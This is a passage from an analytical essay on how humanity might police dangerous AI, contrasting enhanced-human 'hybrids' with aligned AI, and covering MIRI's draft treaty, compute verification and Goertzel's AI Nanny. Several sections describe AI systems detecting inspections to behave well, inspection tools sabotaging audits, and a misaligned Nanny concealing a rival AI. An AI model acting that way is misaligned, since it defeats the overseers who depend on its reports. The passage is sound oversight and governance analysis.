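A state building forbidden AI might also find it harder to deter such a police force with threats. Shulman imagined a superorganism that could destroy a rival in a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own members to retaliation. It could replace them after the war, so the loss would be no worse to it than routine deletion. However, such a police force might also start wars that nobody else would risk.

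All of this requires emulations, so people with implants would have to coordinate in some other way.

### Many enhanced people against one rogue system

Elon Musk and the other founders of OpenAI worried about a single controller of AI, which is roughly what Turchin wanted his upload to be. They hoped to give AI to so many people that those people together could outweigh any dangerous system.

OpenAI's founders also doubted that anyone could prevent AI from being developed. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether a few AI systems under big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They preferred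 many, because independent systems could check one another and work together against bad ones, much as people work together against criminals.

OpenAI (2015) then announced that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that as many people as possible should share in it. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original press release, which included the word "safely" in this goal. The version on OpenAI's website omits it.

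The journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether their plan would also empower a "Dr. Evil". *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes Altman's answer that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones. Altman expected many AIs to stop occasional bad actors in the same way. He thought nothing could counteract a single supremely powerful AI if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

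This is an argument for many AIs, and it supports hybrids only if those AIs are parts of people. Musk hoped to guide AI in that direction. Elektor Magazine quoted him as saying that email, social media and phone apps already make people effectively superhuman, and that people think of these tools as extensions of themselves.

Musk combined the two ideas in an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. He said he was predicting which of the available alternatives would be best, not advocating it. He argued that no company or small group should control advanced AI, because a dictator could steal even a well-managed system. But wide access also required a faster connection to the brain. Musk described people's digital tools as an extra layer of the self, in addition to the instinctive limbic system and the thinking cortex, and said the link to this layer was too slow.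 He thought that making a faster link available to anyone who wanted one would also solve the control problem, "because we are the AI, collectively".

In 2017, Musk said in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* that genetic enhancement was too slow because a person takes twenty years to grow up. He thought his company Neuralink was about 8 to 10 years away (2025 to 2027) from an implant that people without disabilities could use, but said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for people with disabilities.

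Turchin and Denkenberger named Musk as the most prominent backer of safety through a net of AIs. They explained that such a net might defeat a rogue AI because it would start out much more intelligent than any single AI that tried to escape its control. As a crude illustration, suppose that a million enhanced people each contribute one unit of intelligence and a rogue AI starts with a thousand. If the rogue doubles its intelligence every month and the people don't improve at all, they have about ten months to stop it before it catches up.

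Openness would help the net keep this lead. If many teams shared their results, none of them could easily get far ahead of the others, and outsiders would lack some of the benefits of membership. The net could also use up easy sources of growth, such as hardware for sale, before a rogue got to them, and it could watch for teams that suspiciously stopped sharing results. Turchin and Denkenberger gave the example of German scientists who stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, which hinted that they were working on a bomb.

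Unlike Turchin's upload, a net like this would have no central office for a tyrant to capture, and everybody with an enhanced mind could take part in the policing. But it would act only against dangerous systems, so it wouldn't forbid all pure AI.

More recent statements repeat parts of the argument. Olson reported in *Boosting your brain with a chip carries a price* that Musk planned to make more Neuralink implants to help humans keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, a hostile article, quoted Neuralink's DJ Seo on the prospect of communicating with an AI model "at the speed of thought" and hearing its replies through earphones. According to Tokenfeed, Altman and Jakub Pachocki signed an OpenAI plan that describes a future with widely distributed power as safer.

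In 2016, Musk combined the ideas of distributed power and brain implants. In these later statements the two ideas appear separately, and nobody proposes that people with implants should stop dangerous AI, so a defender of the dispersed police has to add that step.

### Three separate claims

Turchin, Shulman and the founders of OpenAI gave different reasons for using human-based minds as the police. Their reasons concerned capability, trustworthiness and legitimacy, and a police force could have any one of these without the others.

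Turchin, Shulman, Musk and Altman all argued in some form that such a police would be more capable, but they compared it with different things. Turchin thought an upload could do what people without AI could not. Shulman compared superorganisms with emulations that put their own survival first, and Musk and Altman wanted many AI users to overpower one bad actor. None of them compared such a police with an aligned AI doing the same work, which is the comparison that matters for choosing between the hybrid path and the direct path. Turchin was pessimistic about alignment, so he had no reason to make it.

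Turchin thought an upload would be more trustworthy because it would be human, with human values and familiar faults. Shulman relied more on testing copies and replacing them before they could change. Altman thought most people were good and could contain the rest.

Nobody here argued at length that such a police would be more legitimate, in the sense that people would have more reason to accept it. The dispersed version comes closest, because OpenAI wanted AI to extend individual wills and Musk wanted anyone to be able to have the brain link. People could then belong to the police as well as live under it. Shulman's joint teams would give each state its own inspectors, which might make a treaty easier to accept, although he proposed them to solve mistrust. Turchin said the least in support of legitimacy. He remarked that people are used to one person governing a country, but he doubted that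 Western society would accept the sacrifice his first upload would have to make.

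## The case for a ban enforced by states while humans are enhanced

Ordinary governments, rather than an upload or superorganism, might do the policing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development everywhere, and they favour using the time to make some people much smarter. Those people would solve alignment so that pure AI could be built safely, rather than compete with it or guard it.

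### How governments would enforce the halt

Yudkowsky and Soares left the details to MIRI's technical governance team, whose preliminary *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the book's website. In the revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They thought that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the delay might be a couple of years.

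The coalition would first limit computing power. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), which is slightly less than some leading models of August 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Someone secretly training a model on 16 of these chips would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

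A limit on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given level of ability requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations would take a single H100 chip about 32 years. After four more years of progress at that rate, the same chip could train an equally capable model in under five months. They would therefore also restrict research on general-purpose AI, and check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in risky organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

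This scheme relies on people watching physical things, whereas Turchin thought that only AI could stop AI. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and its power lines are visible from space. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would also start looking before anyone had built a machine that could outwit them. This partly answers Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubt that humans could hold back general AI indefinitely, since the inspectors would try to keep such AI from being built.

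If a state broke the rules, others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would have to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would not have to take such measures themselves.

Scher and colleagues admitted that the political will for this does not exist yet, and that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI without attracting much notice. Satellites would not help detect that work, so the case for human enforcers is strongest while dangerous AI still needs enormous data centres.

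### What the enhanced people would be for

Yudkowsky and Soares explained their plan for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website. They want people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might understand intelligence well enough to design an aligned superintelligence deliberately. Today's developers "grow" their systems through training, and nobody fully understands the results.

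They don't expect enhanced people to keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares the idea to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race against the Model T. Somebody might eventually build a horse that fast, but other people would build fast cars first. They have similar doubts about implants, because screens already deliver information to the brain quite well. A better device would have to insert knowledge or skills directly, in a format that nobody has decoded. AI researchers might even borrow from a partial decoding before biologists could complete it.

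The website's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* lists reading on several methods of enhancement. Most of it concerns embryos, including iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would breed several generations of embryos from stem cells and choose the most promising each time. Other entries cover gene editing in adult brains and brain-computer interfaces. Of these methods, only the interfaces could produce a hybrid. The page has no separate entry for emulation.

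The draft agreement might even hinder emulation. Scher and colleagues wanted to be able to restrict connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Emulation would need such maps. They also defined AI as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition", which would probably include an emulated person. Implants should be easier to permit, because the coalition could exempt medical technology that it considered safe. None of their suggested conditions for ending the halt mentions enhanced humans, so a government could support the ban and reject enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares welcome such allies, and suggest settling the disagreement over enhancement once the immediate danger has passed.

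In this proposal, enhancement is an aid to research. Turchin wanted to prevent a second transition, to a superintelligence that is pure AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares want it to happen eventually, with enhanced people preparing for it. For them, the hybrid path is at most a step on the direct path, and people could take that step without any hybrids.

Under this plan, the enhanced people would only have to stay sane and decent while becoming somewhat smarter, whereas a person who grew into a superintelligence would have to do so while her mind expanded enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people with ordinary brains and emotions could probably manage the smaller change, though they took the danger of a power grab seriously. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in an institution with good incentives.

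Nielsen was less confident about this kind of technology, arguing in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that brain interfaces and intelligence augmentation might help against a rogue AI but could also backfire by creating new ways to misuse power. His main concern was how much power a technology confers, whoever controls it. A small team that knew how to build an obedient superintelligence would have great power, even if its members were only a little cleverer than Einstein.

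### Why not give the time to ordinary researchers?

The shared-police argument applies to this plan. If governments can maintain a halt for decades, unenhanced researchers can use that time, and nobody has to alter embryos or perform brain surgery.

Yudkowsky and Soares replied that people today are nowhere near solving alignment and would not reliably know if they had solved it. For example, alchemists who thought they had learned to turn lead into gold were wrong every time, even though being mistaken should, in principle, have felt different from knowing. People can usually recover from such mistakes, but they could not recover from wrongly believing that a superintelligence was safe.

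Yudkowsky has long been pessimistic about unaided humanity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes a post from April Fool's Day 2022 in which Yudkowsky called it "obvious" that humanity wouldn't solve alignment. But according to Steven Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve it by trial and error, as they solved flight, if they could survive enough errors.

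A halt gives researchers more time, but they can't test the systems whose behaviour matters most, because nobody may build them while it lasts. Researchers have to infer that behaviour from weaker systems. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the example of Einstein, who worked out general relativity from limited evidence long before satellite clocks could confirm it. They hope that enhanced people could reason this way more reliably and would notice when they were fooling themselves.

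Time alone might not help. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of proposed solutions to alignment are correct, and that reviewers approve 95 per cent of the correct ones but also 20 per cent of the wrong ones. An approved proposal then has a 20 per cent chance of being correct. If researchers build the first one that passes, waiting for more proposals doesn't improve that chance. Enhanced reviewers who approved just 1 per cent of the wrong proposals would raise the chance to about 83 per cent.

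Ordinary reviewers could do about as well by checking each proposal more than once. If three groups all had to approve a proposal and made their mistakes independently, the figure would be about 85 per cent. A long halt would leave time for three reviews or many more.

This calculation depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Alchemists in different cities made the same mistakes because they shared a wrong picture of matter, and alignment researchers might all overlook the same flaw. Rival schools, mathematical proofs and rewards for finding errors could make their mistakes less alike, and more time would help with all three. But enhanced researchers might share blind spots too, especially if they had similar genes and the same teachers. They could at least prove their judgement first on hard problems in other fields, where answers can eventually be checked against nature.

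Enhanced humans may also lack the necessary facts, however intelligent they are. Nielsen described an objection to the idea that superintelligence would greatly speed up science: much of science depends on facts that somebody has to observe, sometimes over long periods, so an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. He thought superintelligence would remove many of these obstacles. Under a halt, though, the missing facts are about how superhuman machines behave, and enhancing humans would not make them available.

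*HIA and X-risk part 1* makes a much more general case, using Bostrom's test for status quo bias. Making humanity less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. This argument fairly challenges people who dismiss enhancement out of hand. But it compares a smarter world with the present one, while the critic compares a smarter world with one in which ordinary researchers get the same decades and perhaps the same money.

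### AI systems as alignment researchers

Ordinary researchers would also have AI to help them. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, aimed to automate alignment research, and Scher and colleagues described this as a key focus for Anthropic's alignment scientists. If automation worked, a short pause might be enough without enhancing humans.

Scher and colleagues accepted that such a plan might work if developers were far more careful than today's, but they thought relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble. Early AI systems with human-level abilities might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones would carry a greater risk of misalignment. The developers would also need systems that either wanted to help or did useful work even if they didn't want to.

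Yudkowsky and Soares also argued that developers can't directly train an AI to produce good plans for aligning superintelligence. Developers can train a chess program because the result of each game shows which moves worked, but nothing comparable shows whether an alignment plan would succeed. Developers also can't safely judge the plans an AI offers, for the same reason that they can't judge their own.

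This objection is strongest against handing the whole alignment problem to AI. Many smaller tasks in alignment have results that people can check. If an AI suggests a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), researchers can attack the defence and see whether it holds. A model could also run experiments or look for holes in a human's argument, where a false alarm would waste little more than time. Success at such tasks would speed up ordinary research, but it would not show that the same model could tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one.

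The draft agreement would leave researchers with roughly this kind of help. The coalition would let people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of these above the training limit in mid-2025. The coalition would ban larger models and cap further training of existing ones at 10²³ operations. Better prompting might still improve their results, but the models would otherwise stay about as capable as when the halt began. After twenty years, researchers would know their weaknesses very well. The objection that automation is a gamble is therefore weaker during a long halt than during a race.

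A halt that began later would start with stronger AI assistants but also with greater danger. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. Once models can do a large part of AI research, governments have to control how people use them as well as how they train new ones. The abilities that make a model good at alignment research would probably also make it harder to leave in general use.

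If even an aligned AI could not solve alignment, it is unclear why enhanced humans would be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on humans being easier to trust. An AI has to be aligned, or at least under control, before its research is of much use, while a human researcher already has roughly human motives. This advantage helps humans start the work but does not ensure that they will finish it.

### How long each route would take

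Ordinary researchers could begin on the first day of the halt. Enhanced ones would arrive later, and how much later depends on the method.

Embryo methods are slow, as Musk objected, because the children have to grow up first. If biologists need 10 years to develop a safe procedure, the children need 25 to grow up and train, and they then spend 10 years on alignment, the halt would have to last 45 years. With a 2 per cent chance of collapse each year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of lasting that long. If ordinary researchers needed 20 years, the halt would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting long enough for them, so the enhanced researchers would have to be about 1.7 times as likely to succeed to make up for the wait. For example, an enhanced team with a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment would do only as well as an ordinary team with a 30 per cent chance.

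Editing the genes of adults or giving them implants would avoid the wait for children to grow up. If either method worked within 10 years and the researchers needed another 10, the plan would take no longer than the ordinary one. But Yudkowsky and Soares said enhancement technology was still in its infancy and gave no timetable. Even the implant that Musk forecast in 2017 would fall far short of one that made people better scientists than Einstein. Emulation is probably further off, since researchers have had trouble emulating a worm.

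Yudkowsky and Soares said enhancement can't replace the halt. They ruled it out as a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, and expected even a large number of enhanced researchers to need years or decades. They were also very uncertain whether the plan would work at all, and recommended it as one of several options to invest in.

Ordinary researchers could start at once, and enhanced ones could join when they were ready. If the ordinary researchers announced a solution before then, say in the fifteenth year, governments would have to decide whether to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues suggested that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had spent years solving related problems and had reached a consensus that their methods worked. But Yudkowsky and Soares distrust that kind of consensus. By their reasoning, governments should keep waiting for the enhanced reviewers,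 even though each extra year would give a secret project another chance to finish first. The record of solved problems would be better evidence than the consensus, although it would come from systems weaker than superintelligence.

Governments would also have to agree on who may build the system. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that no institution today could host such a project without inviting an attack. Rivals would fear a system its makers could not control, and solving alignment would not reassure them, because they would then fear the makers. Scher and colleagues therefore wanted a globally monitored project before anyone lifted the halt.

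Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that smarter people could design better treaties and institutions, and that faster progress in medicine and science would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. If so, enhancement might help the halt last and help researchers make use of it, though regulatory escape could have the opposite effect.

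## Whether both paths need the same police

Until researchers solve alignment, the hybrid path and the direct path would need the same ban. Supporters of the direct path want to forbid only misaligned AI, but nobody yet knows how to tell which systems are misaligned. Ideally, an international body would approve each powerful system after studying its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions this rule but uses a limit on training computation instead, because people understand AI safety too poorly to spell the rule out. That limit stops aligned and misaligned systems alike. A government on the direct path would therefore enforce roughly the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, and a government waiting for hybrids could enforce the same one.

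The two jobs differ later. Once researchers can align powerful AI, police on the direct path have to let aligned systems run and stop all others. Once hybrids exist, police on the hybrid path have to let people run powerful AI as part of themselves and stop anyone from running it outside a hybrid.

### A simple ban and a tempting one

The hybrid path's rule looks easier to check, because whether a system contains a human sounds like a plain fact, while whether it is aligned depends on what it would do in situations nobody has seen. Testing doesn't settle whether a system is aligned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, and notes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what an AI can do. Models are also getting better at detecting tests, so an inspector may see good behaviour only because the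 model has detected the inspection.

The direct path's police would also have to check whose goals an AI serves. Turchin and Denkenberger thought developers would gladly buy a method that could align any AI, since it would protect them and let them choose the goals. But a buyer could choose selfish and dangerous goals. The police would still have to stop an AI that serves a would-be dictator, even though it is aligned with its owner.

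However, inspectors might not have to judge alignment themselves. Researchers could judge each model once and list the approved ones, and inspectors would then only check that chips run listed models. Scher discusses such lists as a way to keep chips from running models that can do forbidden research. Confirming that a model matches an approved copy is much easier than judging whether it is aligned. It is still hard in practice, because companies keep their software and hardware secret, and the closest precedent, the digital locks on films and music, has a poor record. But the direct path requires solving alignment anyway, so the list would require little extra work.

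Emulations could also go on a list, since they are software and inspectors could compare a running copy with a tested one. That comparison would not work for a chemist with an implant, because her brain changes every day and her exocortex changes with it.

The hybrid path's total ban on pure AI also forbids useful systems. Even if a pure AI could design cancer drugs and every expert agreed it was safe, it would still be illegal. A company that ran it secretly could make a fortune and save lives, and would probably find sympathetic staff and customers. On the direct path, the same company could apply for a licence. Few people want a misaligned AI for its own sake, so most of the remaining violators would be developers who skipped the safety work or wanted goals that nobody would license.

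How many organisations are tempted to break the rules can matter more than how simple the rules are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations could build a forbidden system. Under a total ban, 1 per cent of them try each year and the police stop 95 per cent of attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 39 per cent. If licences for aligned AI cut the share that try to 0.1 per cent, that chance would fall to about 18 per cent even if the police stopped only 80 per cent of attempts. The police would have to miss half of all attempts before the licensing system did as badly as the ban.

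These figures may make the direct path look better than it is. Legal hybrids would meet some of the demand, since the chemist can design cancer drugs too. A licensed AI industry would also give violators trained staff to hire, and make their hiring and chip orders look legitimate. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would reduce frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The reduction would probably be smaller if thousands of companies held licences. But the hybrid path also needs an AI industry, to build the exocortices, so stigma and a simple rule would work best in a world that allowed neither hybrids nor aligned AI.

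### One human and a thousand agents

Suppose a company runs a thousand AI agents, which do research, write code and negotiate contracts. One employee has an implant that shows her the agents' proposals and sends back her yes or no. The company registers itself as a hybrid. Each agent makes a proposal every ten minutes, so she receives 48,000 in an eight-hour day and has 0.6 seconds for each. She can't seriously judge them at that rate, but the police still need a rule that distinguishes this company from a real hybrid.

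If the rule requires a human signature, the company passes. The closest match in Scher's catalogue is a statement, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. He thought such statements would be easy to collect but useless against a highly competent violator. One signature from an employee who depends on the company for her salary is even weaker evidence. The company also passes if the rule requires a working implant, because it has already bought one.

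Inspectors could check how often the human in an exocortex rejects her agents' proposals, but a low rate is ambiguous. If she rejects five out of 48,000, she may be approving almost everything without looking, or the agents may know her so well that they rarely suggest anything she would dislike, which is what a good exocortex should do. To find out which, inspectors could plant 200 proposals that go against her stated aims. If she approves 190 of them, she is not controlling what the agents do.

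If she stops all 200, the result is harder to interpret. The agents may have warned her about the planted proposals because they serve her, or because they recognised a test and wanted to pass it. The inspectors then have to work out whether an AI really pursues somebody's goals when it may know they are watching, which is the same problem that made the direct path's rule hard to check.

A limit on chips per person would avoid the question, because inspectors can count chips and people. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each person could attach up to 16 chips to herself, and each agent needed one chip, the company would need 63 employees to run its thousand agents. Each employee would oversee about 16 agents and might actually read what they proposed.

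But the limit would weaken with time. If the number of agents that a chip can run tripled every year, 16 chips could run about 1,300 agents after four years, and the company could go back to a single employee. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but that would weaken every honest hybrid along with the fraudulent ones. Defenders of the hybrid path can therefore rely on a simple limit that inspectors check by counting only if they accept weak hybrids. Inspectors would have to investigate strong hybrids one by one.

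### What inspectors can find without superhuman AI

On either path, the police would probably start with hardware. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) describes Anthony Berglas's proposal to stop making more powerful processors and, ideally, destroy existing ones. Bill Joy wanted people to give up superintelligence research, and expected enforcement to require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale.

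Recent proposals are more precise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a system in which the owners of computing power declare what they use it for, and a verifier checks that permitted activities account for all large-scale use. A verifier who can do this doesn't need to know how to recognize a misaligned AI. The framework could also confirm that a model complies with the rules, but only if somebody supplies the right tests.

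In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divided the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expected the first two to be feasible with existing kinds of technology. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can cut its power. New chips are easy to track because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors and ordinary software could monitor all of these companies.

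Hidden chips are much harder to police. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly because it needs large water-cooled chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks more ordinary. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside, and use about as much electricity as a mid-size business, of which there are millions. If the owner hides the site, inspectors can't fully rule out even a data centre with 100,000 H100s, though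 one that large would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

The proposed limits on training computation differ enough to affect how easily someone could break them in secret. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which a hundred H100 chips in a shipping container could reach in about four months. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would set the limit at 10²⁷. A hundred chips would need about 320 years to reach that, while 100,000 chips would need about four months and would probably attract attention. Inspectors could therefore enforce the higher limit much more reliably, but it would allow models trained with a thousand times as much computation.

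Research leaves even fewer physical traces than training. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knew of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Police can still reward whistleblowers and interview the experts, since there are probably only tens of thousands of them. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator needs to hide only its computers. Scher considered secret data centres the hardest problem.

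None of these methods gives an advantage to hybrids or aligned AI, because a chip gives off the same heat in either case. A satellite can detect an unregistered data centre, but not whether a human brain is connected to it.

### How strong the police must be and how long they must last

Both paths need police who can act on what they find. Turchin and Denkenberger compared an AI agency with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When that agency fails, they wrote, coalitions of states impose sanctions, as on Iran and North Korea, or use military force, as in Iraq. They thought an AI agency would have to be so much tighter and faster that it would amount to a world government, armed with cyberweapons or even nuclear weapons. They expected little support for such a body unless a spectacular accident came first.

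After the initial ban, the two paths need police of different strengths. The direct path's police could use licensed aligned AI, which might be able to counter an illegal system even after it was running. The hybrid path's police can't use capable pure AI because their own rule forbids it, and the usual argument for having such police is that pure AI would eventually outperform hybrids. They therefore have to stop a violator before the system runs. That means enforcing a lower limit on computing power, and the lower the limit, the smaller the sites that inspectors have to find. If the police exempted themselves from the rule, they would still need an aligned AI.

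This gets worse over time. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s to build today and that better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of three each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues give for training. The requirement would fall to 10,000 chips in about two years and to a hundred in a little over six. If a ban on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year, a violator would still need about 2,600 chips after 20 years, but only about two after 60. Policing the world for 20 years while researchers solve alignment is therefore a very different job from keeping pure AI illegal for 60 years or forever.

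Koopmanschap and Barten describe a way to reduce this problem. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can disappear afterwards. The hidden chips would also wear out. But as dangerous AI came to need less advanced hardware, secret chip factories would become practical, and somebody might manage with ordinary graphics cards or processors, which their analysis leaves out. Tracking could sustain a ban for the first few decades, but probably not for a century.

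Even if people on the direct path solved alignment in year 20, somebody could still build a misaligned AI on two chips in year 60. But aligned AI systems would have had 40 years to prepare, and might be able to contain a small, late rival that human inspectors had missed. Hybrids could do the same only if they had kept improving about as fast as pure AI would have, and a strict limit on chips per person would prevent them from keeping up.

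### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011) would not have considered inspectors and satellites sufficient. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, he argued from five premises: nobody can realistically halt technology; as technology advances, people need less intelligence and fewer resources to do great damage; humans also become less able to watch for such damage as technology advances; an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world; and a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

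He had proposed something similar before, a monitoring system that Yampolskiy lists under the name "Singularity Steward". The Nanny's intelligence would be only "somewhat" above ours, though Goertzel suggested this might mean as far above humans as humans are above apes. Besides the surveillance and the robots, he gave it a set of built-in goals:

- It must not change these goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
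- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It should help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- It should stop any technology that would keep it from carrying out its other goals.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance.
- It should listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

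The Nanny would serve the direct path, because it would eventually hand over to more powerful AI. A permanent ban on pure AI is supposed to prevent that transition. A defender of hybrids who wanted to use the Nanny would have to remove the goal of handing over, and probably reject the fifth premise too.

The list also helps explain why Muehlhauser and Salamon thought a safe Nanny would require almost all the safety work of a self-improving AI. The Nanny needs a detailed and accurate picture of human values to know what a strong majority would oppose. It has to accept correction from people while also resisting changes to its goals. After 200 years it has to give up power it could easily keep. Each of these is a large part of the alignment problem. The Nanny avoids one other part, which is keeping its goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself into something far more intelligent.

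Goertzel thought this was decisive. When somebody suggested that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a self-improving AI that stayed friendly, he called the idea "wholly implausible". He was probably right, and a commenter on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* agreed that a Nanny would take less understanding, but objected to Goertzel's certainty that he could design one. However, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only that the two projects share most of their safety work. That can be true even if the Nanny is somewhat easier, and hybrids keep their lead only if the Nanny is easier by enough to pass the threshold worked out earlier.

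Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals perfectly. He relied partly on giving it the goal of listening, and conceded that it might misunderstand that goal too. He answered the fear that it would become a dictator by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built around fixed goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. This argument works only if the Nanny's builders can give it the right goals.

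He expected that to be fairly manageable in a design with explicit goals, such as OpenCog, but possibly much harder in a close copy of the human brain that its designers barely understood. Today's trained systems are more like the brain copy in this respect. The warning also applies to Turchin's upload, although Turchin would answer that nobody has to write goals into a person.

### Four levels of AI Nanny

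Turchin and Denkenberger sorted possible Nannies into four levels of intelligence, with Goertzel's at the top. The table's descriptions are theirs, but the answers in the last two columns go beyond what they wrote.

| Level | What it is | Could it stop a capable pure AI? | Would it need alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban | Before somebody builds it, while that still takes a lot of hardware | No |
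| 2 | A large AI that relies on stored knowledge, or an upload, directing the surveillance | Perhaps in its early stages | For the AI, in part; for the upload, people must trust a person instead |
| 3 | An AI police made up of many narrow AIs | Perhaps in its early stages, if the tools keep up with violators | At first only reliable tools, later probably more |
| 4 | Goertzel's Nanny, which is a superintelligence | Probably | Almost all of it |

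Most of the verification work described above belongs to level 1. It shows that people can restrain AI for a time without knowing how to align it. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* similarly treats the ability to hold AI back and the ability to develop it safely as different kinds of competence. But a level 1 police has to stop a superintelligence before it is running. Once it has copied itself to computers around the world, cutting the power to one data centre will achieve little.

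At level 2, Turchin and Denkenberger imagined an AI whose strength came from a huge store of data and ready-made solutions. Its opaque modules would make it hard to improve, its size would keep it from leaking onto the internet, and an international project would control it. These features might well stop the Nanny from escaping control, but they would not make it honest. Its operators would know about a distant laboratory mainly through what it showed them, so a misaligned Nanny could protect a rival AI by leaving it out of a report. The operators would need other ways to check, such as sending inspectors to randomly chosen laboratories.

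Level 3 requires less trust, at least at first. Scher proposed that AI tools read all the code at high-risk companies and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors need not see trade secrets. He warned that the tools might lack the skill, fall for tricks, or sabotage the inspection. Inspectors can test for skill and for resistance to tricks by planting forbidden code. Sabotage is a small version of the alignment problem, but inspectors could reduce the danger by giving the same code to several unrelated tools and checking wherever their reports differed.

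That works while the tools are simple and the people who run them can understand the code. But violators will use better AI to hide their work, and the police will then want better AI to detect it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this kind of pressure to eventually lead to narrow AI being replaced. The police would move from level 3 towards level 4 and need more alignment at each step. A halt on AI development would slow this process, because it would also limit violators' AI.

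Both paths could therefore share a police equally only at level 1 and in the early years of level 3. Such a police can provide more time, but it is poorly suited to enforcing the permanent ban on pure AI that the hybrid path may require.

### The AI inside the hybrid

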